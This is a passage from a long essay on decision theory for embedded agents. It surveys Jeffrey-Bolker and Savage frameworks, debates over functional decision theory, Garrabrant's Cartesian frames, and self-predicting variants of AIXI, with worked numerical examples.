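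The agent's model therefore contains a boundary again, but a weaker one than Alexei's. The special propositions are logically but not probabilistically independent of the world. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can think the opaque box is probably full given the special proposition for taking one box. She can also have ordinary credences about what her body will do, so version 1 of the charge still doesn't apply.

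This weaker boundary can be useful. Schwarz imagines someone who will get a reward if she closes her eyes unintentionally and a punishment if she closes them intentionally. She sensibly decides to keep them open. If she did close them, it would probably be by accident. "I close my eyes" therefore has a high expected utility under both causal and evidential decision theory, even though choosing to close them would be a mistake.

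The robot that might be faulty had the reverse problem. Taking the $10 looked bad to it because, if it did so, a fault would probably be the cause. But if the fault is in the robot's arm, the special proposition for choosing the $10 is no evidence of a fault, and the robot can value that choice at almost $10. The problem returns if the fault is in the software that makes the choice.

The boundary between agent and world causes problems when the world can interfere with the agent's thinking. Suppose she suspects that a demon is monitoring her brain and will strike her down if he detects that she is about to decide to turn left. This looks like a good reason not to decide on left. But the demon always strikes before she finishes deciding, so the probability that he strikes given that she decides on left is zero, and the threat does not lower the expected utility of that decision. Schwarz is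 inclined to apply decision theory only when the agent has full control over her decisions, and worries that he may also have to exclude cases where she only suspects that she lacks it. This restriction matters little for a theory of hikers and marksmen, but it matters more for a theory of Emmy, because the world can damage or alter her while she is thinking.

### Richness and austerity

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein published *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* in February 2025. Herrmann had already worked with Garrabrant on *Cartesian Frames*. Their paper proposes two tests of whether a theory treats an agent as part of nature from her own point of view. The first, richness, requires the theory to represent every proposition she can meaningfully consider, including propositions about what she will do and what she will believe later. The second,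 austerity, requires it to include only events that she thinks are possible.

Savage's theory fails the test of richness because it assigns no probabilities to the agent's acts. It also fails the test of austerity because she has to rank every function from states to outcomes, even one that yields nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory passes both tests, since its algebra includes her acts and can leave out whatever she thinks is impossible.

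*Subjective Naturalism* also distinguishes a framework from a decision rule, because people often use one name, such as "Savage's decision theory", for both. Jeffrey's framework is usually associated with the evidential rule because he first stated that rule in it, but using the framework doesn't commit anyone to the rule.

The distinction between frameworks and rules settles part of the dispute. Version 1 of the charge is about frameworks, so it doesn't apply to an agent in Jeffrey's framework, whichever rule she follows. Version 3 is about rules, so someone who dislikes Pearl's deletion of arrows can keep Jeffrey's framework and use a different rule. Version 2 can apply because of either Savage's framework or the causal rule.

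In the discussion under the essay, a commenter replied that Savage's theory can be rich too if its terms are read broadly. On this reading, a state is whatever determines the outcome once the act is given, whether or not it concerns the outside world, and an act is anything the agent ranks. This works for most facts about the agent. Today's states could include the walker's habits, her mood and what she will do tomorrow. They still can't include her present act, because Savage's acts need an outcome in every state.

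Samet and Schmeidler (2019), in *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making*, bring Savage's model closer to Jeffrey's. Like Aumann, they use states that also describe outcomes, and they get such states from Savage's model by fixing an act. Suppose the walker's act is to leave her umbrella at home. "I get wet" is then an event with probability 0.6, and she can rank such events by conditional expected utility, as Jeffrey's agent does. But because the act is fixed, she isn't uncertain about what she will do.

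Another commenter's puzzle shows why credences should take the present act into account. On each of seven days, someone wakes up, chooses one of two envelopes and then forgets her choice. One envelope holds $100. On the first day it is a random one, and on each later day it is the one she didn't choose the day before. Because she can't choose at random, we can assume that she picks the same envelope every day, so she can win only on the first day.

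If she thinks each envelope has a 50% chance of holding the money whatever she does, she expects to win 7 × $50 = $350. The commenter concludes that no credence in "the money is in envelope 1 today" would serve her well. In Jeffrey's framework, she can use a better credence, one that is conditional on her choice. Given that she chooses envelope 1, the money is in it today only if this is the first day and she is lucky, which has probability 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14. Over seven days, she then expects to win 7 × $100 × 1/14 = $50, which is what she will win on average.

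Austerity is harder to defend than richness because, under austerity, a robot that is certain it won't take the $10 doesn't have that better option. When a reader asked how austerity fits with reasoning about what might have been, one of the philosophers called the tension "a feature, not a bug". In his example, someone chooses an empty room, learns that the other room held $100 and thinks, "I should have entered the other room." The useful part of that thought is about similar choices in the future. This explains well how people learn from repeated choices, but it doesn't help a robot that faces the two bills once and already knows which it will take.

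Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein don't claim that the framework solves every problem of embedded agency, and Herrmann thinks it still lacks an account of control. One possible account is based on Schwarz's robot, which learns what it can control by seeing what follows from its choices.

London and Mohseni (2025) have since used the framework, in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, to study when someone should stop to clarify what she wants before she acts. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and think they can either fight over it or divide it. Then they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so they can divide it in a way that suits them both.

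London and Mohseni model this as splitting one proposition into finer ones. Suppose the arborist values getting the seeds at 8 and the rind at 2, and thinks each equally likely if they divide the orange. "Divide the orange" is then worth 5 to her, but once she has separated the two possibilities, she can propose the one worth 8. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has a positive expected value. The 5 depends on the arborist's credences about how she would carry out her act, which counts against Spohn's claim that such credences play no role. But London and Mohseni suspect that similar results hold in Savage's framework, so their theorem doesn't show that an agent has to use Jeffrey's.

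### Demski's case for Jeffrey and Bolker

Demski took up Jeffrey's framework soon after *Embedded Agency*, in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He argues against the view that a rational agent's beliefs are about complete physical descriptions of the universe and that her utility is a computable function assigning each description a number. He calls this way of describing the world the "view from nowhere", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory doesn't require complete descriptions. The agent has expectations about whatever she can think about, and the theory treats tables and chairs no differently from quarks.

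In one of his examples, someone gets a utility of 10 if she ever pushes a button and −10 if she never does. Her history can be written as a string of digits, with a 0 for each day she waits and a 1 for the day she pushes. To compute her utility from the string, a program has to search for the 1, and if there isn't one it will search forever.

Jeffrey's agent needs only a probability that she will never push the button. If she puts it at 20%, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. Pushing now is worth 10, so she pushes. The calculation relies on a credence about her own future acts, so Demski and Jeffrey agree that such credences are important.

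Demski's argument also weakens one part of version 4. An embedded agent can't store a complete hypothesis about her world, but in this framework she doesn't need one. The rest of version 4 still stands. Keeping her expectations consistent with one another can take a lot of computation, and Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms don't specify how a limited agent should do it.

Demski says that his real position rests on logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and others developed for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't been proved or disproved. An agent using it can revise her expectations however she likes, as long as nobody can too easily exploit them with bets. But if waiting has a real benefit, such an agent could put off pushing the button forever while still thinking she will probably push it one day.

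A later reviewer of the essay thought that Jeffrey and Bolker's framework offers only "some hint of a solution". Demski doesn't specify a language for the agent's propositions or explain how observations should change their desirability. The reviewer thought he had yet to show that logical induction could fill these gaps. The criticism seems fair, because Jeffrey's theory describes the beliefs and desires of an agent who is part of her world but doesn't explain how a mind of limited size could maintain them.

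### Judging a choice and building a chooser

Some philosophers think the two sides are mostly asking different questions. MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, writes that supporters of the theory usually want to know the best decision procedure, whereas causal and evidential decision theory are meant as criteria of rightness. A criterion specifies which acts are rational, and a procedure is what an agent follows. The best procedure can lead to acts that the criterion counts as irrational. For example, a causal decision theorist can think it rational to take both boxes and still advise an engineer to build a robot that takes one, if the predictor hasn't yet examined the robot, because the engineer's choice then affects the prediction.

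Schwarz would answer the engineer's question by keeping causal decision theory and changing what the agents care about. In his example, a woman and her clone each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Under causal decision theory, each should confess if she cares only about her own sentence. Schwarz would build agents who care about each other's sentences as much as their own. If the clone stays silent, their sentences then total two years if the woman also stays silent and ten if she confesses. If the clone confesses, the total is ten either way, so silence is never worse. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise. Everitt and colleagues think they are fairly common.

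Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, denies that the two questions are so different. He argues that the same standards apply to decisions made by brains and by computers, just as the same rules of arithmetic apply to people and calculators. If brains could be copied, causal decision theorists could face their own copies in a prisoner's dilemma, and their theory would have practical consequences for them. Bensinger thinks that people often talk about "control" and "choice" as though humans weren't part of nature, and that cases involving copies and predictors reveal this mistake.

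Bensinger also argues that an agent who accepted causal decision theory would want to replace it. Her new rule would take account of links with other agents that arose after the change, but ignore links that arose before it. In his example, someone who changes her rule at 20 would coordinate with friends if they came to think alike the following summer, but not if they think alike because they grew up together. He sees no principled reason why it should matter when a link arose.

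Part of this misses MacAskill's distinction, which applies to people as much as to machines. One can defend a criterion even if it recommends following some other rule. Many people think utilitarianism does this, because constantly calculating everyone's happiness would make people less happy, but they don't think this refutes utilitarianism.

But Bensinger makes a good point about an agent who rewrites her own rule. An engineer who compares robots from outside is in Alexei's position, whereas an agent who redesigns herself is part of what she is designing. The engineer's question therefore doesn't remove the problem of embedded agency.

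MacAskill uses a case about a bomb to illustrate a drawback of judging agents by their long-run results. An agent must choose between two boxes. She can see a live bomb in one, and the other costs only a small sum to take. A predictor who is almost never wrong put the bomb there because he predicted that she would avoid it. Functional decision theory recommends taking the box with the bomb, because if the theory recommends that, the predictor would almost certainly have left the box empty. Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend paying for the other box. Since the agent can see the bomb, it seems exactly right to hold its presence fixed while comparing acts, though version 2 of the charge treats holding a state fixed in this way as a defect.

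The distinction between criteria and procedures also gives philosophers a partial answer to version 4. Schwarz points out that real people don't consciously work out expected utilities whenever they face a choice, and he sees no reason to think that ideally rational people would. A criterion can be correct even if nobody can compute it, just as a chess move can be best even if no player can find it. But causal and evidential decision theory both start from the agent's credences, and the standard laws of probability require her to be certain of every logical truth. No real agent is, so even as criteria the two theories don't yet settle what a real agent should do.

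## 2020 to 2026: formal theories that model the boundary or remove it

Demski and Garrabrant had argued that setting up a decision problem is mostly a matter of dividing the universe into an agent and everything else. Garrabrant then developed a theory of such divisions in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), and Garrabrant and colleagues presented part of it to philosophers in 2021.

### One world, many frames

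A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair. It can be written as a matrix with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns, and a world in each cell. The worlds that appear in the matrix make up the frame's image. The 2021 paper leaves probabilities to future work.

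The umbrella problem gives a frame with two rows, two columns and four worlds. If the walker can look outside before she chooses, the frame gains two rows, "take it only if it rains" and "take it only if it doesn't". In Garrabrant's terms, she can now observe the rain, because she can make her choice depend on it. She controls whether she takes the umbrella, because she takes it in every column of one row and leaves it in every column of another.

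Garrabrant proves that no agent can observe a fact that she controls. If the walker could make her choice depend on whether she takes the umbrella, she would have the option of taking it exactly when she doesn't take it, and no world fits that option. This result gives Levi some support without relying on bets. But the walker may still have a credence about such a fact, even though she can't base her choice on it.

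A frame can also include worlds in which the agent never exists. Garrabrant adds a column in which a meteor hits the Earth before the walker is born. Both cells in that column hold the same world, so no fact can be true in every cell of one row and false in every cell of the other, and the walker therefore controls nothing. She can still ensure that, if there is no meteor, she takes an umbrella.

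As an illustration of what moving the boundary does, suppose two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs from Broome's example. One frame puts the twin in the environment:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 5 each | program 0, twin 7 |
| Program defects | program 7, twin 0 | 1 each |

The image contains all four worlds, because a frame needs a world for every pair of options. The program controls its own move but not its twin's, and defecting pays more in both columns. Another frame treats both programs as one agent:

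| | Everything else |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 each |
| Both defect | 1 each |

Now the image contains only two worlds. The agent controls both moves, and cooperating pays more.

Two of the theory's operations turn the larger matrix into the smaller one. Internalizing moves the twin's choice from the environment into the agent, which produces a single column with four rows, one for each combination of moves. Committing then deletes the two rows in which the programs make different moves. Only this deletion removes the worlds that can't happen, and the theory doesn't require it, so someone has to know that the programs are identical.

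This is why Garrabrant prefers frames to physical boundaries in *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant 2022). A physical boundary sorts objects, such as atoms into those of the United States and those of Canada, while a frame sorts the states that the world could be in. Listing all the atoms in the two machines gives the team with four combinations of moves. To pick out the single agent with two options, one has to say which states are possible. Garrabrant thinks that algorithms, and anything that its environment predicts, need frames for this reason.

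He also allows for a "thick" boundary that belongs to both sides, so that agent and environment vary independently only once the state of the boundary is fixed. The boundary might include the history of how an agent developed. This fits imperfect copies better than either matrix does, since two programs from the same engineer may share some behaviors but not others.

Garrabrant writes that a division into agent and environment "gives us all our counterfactuals". If so, the two matrices restate the dispute about the twins without settling it. A causal decision theorist will use the larger matrix, and Yudkowsky and Soares will use the smaller one. The theory doesn't determine which to use, and isn't meant to, because it describes what an agent could do, not what she should do. It also takes the agent's free choice among her options as basic, so version 3 of the charge is true of every frame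 by design. The theory does show that we can use the boundary without mistaking it for a feature of the world.

Garrabrant's next project, finite factored sets, tried to do without that building block. AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), a podcast interview, describes its aim as modelling how things depend on one another "without baking in primitive notions of 'belief' or 'agency'". Garrabrant had hoped to find a single correct way to divide the world into independent parts, but by 2022 he no longer thought it would be that simple.

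Adding the agent's internal states to a model doesn't remove the boundary either. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, a forum post, adds them to the usual actions, observations and environment states. An agent in this model can consider changing the rule that maps its internal states to actions. But the model leaves out whatever else would change along with the rule, such as the behavior of a second robot that runs the same rule, and the post lists this as an open problem.

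### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

The most direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions the same way it predicts percepts. Researchers had mostly assumed that this would fail, without proving it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Hutter analyze the resulting agent, which they call joint AIXI.

AIXI's hypotheses take actions as given and output percepts. Joint AIXI's hypotheses output the whole history, both actions and percepts. When joint AIXI considers an action, it conditions on it:

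weight of hypothesis i given the action = wᵢ × νᵢ(history, action) / Σⱼ wⱼ × νⱼ(history, action)

Here wᵢ is the hypothesis's starting weight and νᵢ is the probability it gives to the history so far together with the action under consideration. Joint AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward, as in evidential decision theory. The calculation never divides by zero, because the hypotheses together give every finite history a nonzero probability.

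AIXI went left in the earlier example, where a 3-bit program rewards only going left (with 1) and a 5-bit program rewards only going right (with 3). Now suppose, for illustration, that the programs also predict the action. The short one gives going left a probability of 0.9 and the long one gives it 0.1. If joint AIXI goes right, that is evidence for the long program:

expected reward of right = 3 × (1/32 × 0.9) / (1/32 × 0.9 + 1/8 × 0.1) ≈ 2.08

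The same calculation for going left gives about 0.97, so joint AIXI goes right.

Wyeth and Hutter prove their negative result in a simple environment where the agent picks 0 or 1 in each cycle and receives that number as its reward. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the action. The probability it assigns to the whole run of correct rewards falls to zero, while the probability AIXI assigns stays above a fixed positive number.

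AIXI has this guarantee because of its boundary. One of its hypotheses is "the reward equals the action". This is right whatever the actions are, so no evidence counts against it. Each of Joint AIXI's hypotheses must predict the actions as well as the rewards, so one that is right about the rewards can lose weight to hypotheses that predict the actions better.

Some of the programs behind the hypotheses stop producing output, so joint AIXI's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. If one rescales them to add up to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment whatever the actions are, even on the bad sequence. So the lasting error on that sequence comes from programs that fit the history so far and then stop, not from continued predictions of the wrong reward. These programs keep regaining a sizeable share of the weight, so joint AIXI repeatedly assigns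 substantial probability to the history ending. Rescaling removes them from the prediction. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to environments that involve chance, but nobody has settled this.

They also describe a third agent, which has joint AIXI's hypotheses but updates their weights only on percepts, not on its own actions, as causal decision theory would in this setting. The third agent's probability for the true percepts is always at least a fixed fraction of AIXI's, so it regains the guarantee. Joint AIXI's problem therefore comes from treating its own actions as evidence about the rest of the world, not from having hypotheses about itself.

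This result counts less against the view that conditioning is all an embedded agent needs than it seems to, because it assumes that an adversary picks the actions. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce a sequence like the bad one. Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case because joint AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypotheses, so they have no useful guarantee about what those actions will be. They don't know whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments.

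### Agents that fit their own hypotheses

Joint AIXI predicts its actions using hypotheses that can't contain it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, uses two players to explain why adding the missing hypothesis isn't enough. If player 1's policy isn't among player 2's hypotheses, adding it changes what player 2 should do. Player 1 then needs a new hypothesis about player 2, which changes what player 1 should do, and so on. The players need a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it.

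In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute built such a set using a reflective oracle, which answers questions such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than one half?" The program in question may query the same oracle, so it could ask this question about its own output and then do the opposite of the answer. This doesn't cause a contradiction, because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly the one in the question. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the probability is exactly one half and either answer is allowed.

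Reflective AIXI is AIXI with hypotheses that can use a reflective oracle. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs, so it can learn to predict those agents. It also has no reason to treat its own actions as an adversary's. At least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program's guesses about it eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better computability result than any known for AIXI, and they call reflective AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness.

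Meulemans and colleagues dispute how embedded reflective AIXI is. They class it as decoupled because its hypotheses are still about an environment separate from its own policy. They also class Self-AIXI, a 2023 variant, as decoupled, although it has credences about its own policy. Version 1 of the charge is false of Self-AIXI. But its actions change only its beliefs about its policy, and its percepts change only its beliefs about the environment, so its own choice gives it no evidence about what a twin will do.

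In their own theory, each hypothesis is a whole universe that produces the agent's actions along with everything else. To illustrate, suppose a program in the prisoner's dilemma thinks there is a 30% chance that its opponent is a copy of it. Otherwise the opponent is unrelated and equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the program's move is no evidence about which opponent it has, then conditioning gives

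value of cooperating = 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 3.25

value of defecting = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1

so it cooperates.

The agent is uncertain which universe it is in, and some candidate universes run its program twice, so ordinary conditioning captures the logical link that Everitt and colleagues' graphs leave out. A prior that favors short programs also gives these universes more weight. If a program takes 1,000 bits to write out, a universe that runs it twice takes little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while one that runs two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a prior always makes an agent's policy informative about its environment.

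An agent with a boundary can behave the same way if it believes its environment copies its moves. The smaller of the two matrices for the twins also fits this belief, since a frame doesn't record why the moves match. Meulemans and colleagues reply that the belief is false, because the twin is a separate agent and the first agent's move doesn't affect it. They also think high credence in a copying environment is harder to justify than high credence in a universe with two copies of one program.

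Their theory also answers Demski and Garrabrant's complaint that an embedded agent has no function from acts to outcomes. The agent builds one from its own credences by keeping the probability of each percept given each action and dropping its prediction of what it will do. It then searches for the policy that scores best. The boundary between agent and world returns during this search, but the agent derives it from beliefs about a world that includes itself.

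Meulemans and colleagues go further and argue that interventions suit only an agent who is separate from what she models. For any other agent, they say, interventions are artificial and worsen predictions. Their argument doesn't refute causal decision theory, because a causal decision theorist can accept every prediction about the twin and still defect.

Conditioning also brings back the problem of the $5 and the $10. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, however poor, there are beliefs that make it the best one and that the agent will never see evidence against while following it. The agent only has to believe that any departure from the policy would be disastrous. AIXI can get stuck this way too, but an embedded agent can also take its own departure as a sign that it lives in a bad universe, much as the possibly faulty robot took reaching for the $10 as a sign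 of a fault. As before, random exploration could show the agent that its beliefs are wrong, but it could also destroy the agent.

### Smaller than the world

These recent theories separate the two complaints in version 4, that the agent's reasoning is unlimited and that the agent is not part of the world it models. Reflective AIXI can belong to a world that it considers, and Meulemans and colleagues' agents are part of every universe they consider. But all of these agents are as powerful as anything in those worlds. They consult an oracle that no computer can fully reproduce, and its answers take no time or computation, so they never have to decide when to stop thinking, unlike an agent facing Soares's box of prizes.

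The theory of reflective AIXI can explain why that agent is a good design for a world full of similar agents, but engineers can't use it to judge whether a robot with a small memory and a slow processor is well designed. Wyeth and Hutter call the agent's unlimited computing power a serious limitation, and add that it is unclear what the theory implies about an agent that improves itself. Meulemans and colleagues' agents are idealised in one more way, since they must all use the same oracle to predict each other consistently.

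Large language models resemble Meulemans and colleagues' agents in one way, because a single model predicts both the system's own words and the words it receives. But the guarantees for those agents require the true universe to be among the hypotheses, and Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical system to fail to meet that condition. They don't know how quickly the benefits would fade.

Cartesian frames require less of the agent, because the worlds in a frame can be as coarse as one likes. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone may ask for chocolate or not, and four environments differ in which fruit is on offer and whether there is any chocolate. If she likes apples and oranges equally, she can describe the worlds by how much she enjoys her snack, which reduces the four environments to two. A small agent could store the smaller frame. But one has to start from the larger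 frame to check that the smaller one leaves out nothing important, as Savage found when he looked for a test of small worlds. Garrabrant and colleagues hope their theory will help with his problem, but they don't claim to have solved it.

Wyeth and Hutter set aside a more radical departure from AIXI, Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021). It builds on an approach in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, and so can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. This addresses the objection that a small agent can't store even one complete hypothesis, but it doesn't by itself keep the reasoning from requiring a lot of computation.

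None of the philosophers claims that their framework solves this problem. Even Jeffrey's agent, who can do without a complete hypothesis, must keep infinitely many preferences consistent. The complaint about unlimited reasoning therefore applies equally to the philosophers' theories and to the embedded versions of AIXI that researchers built in response.
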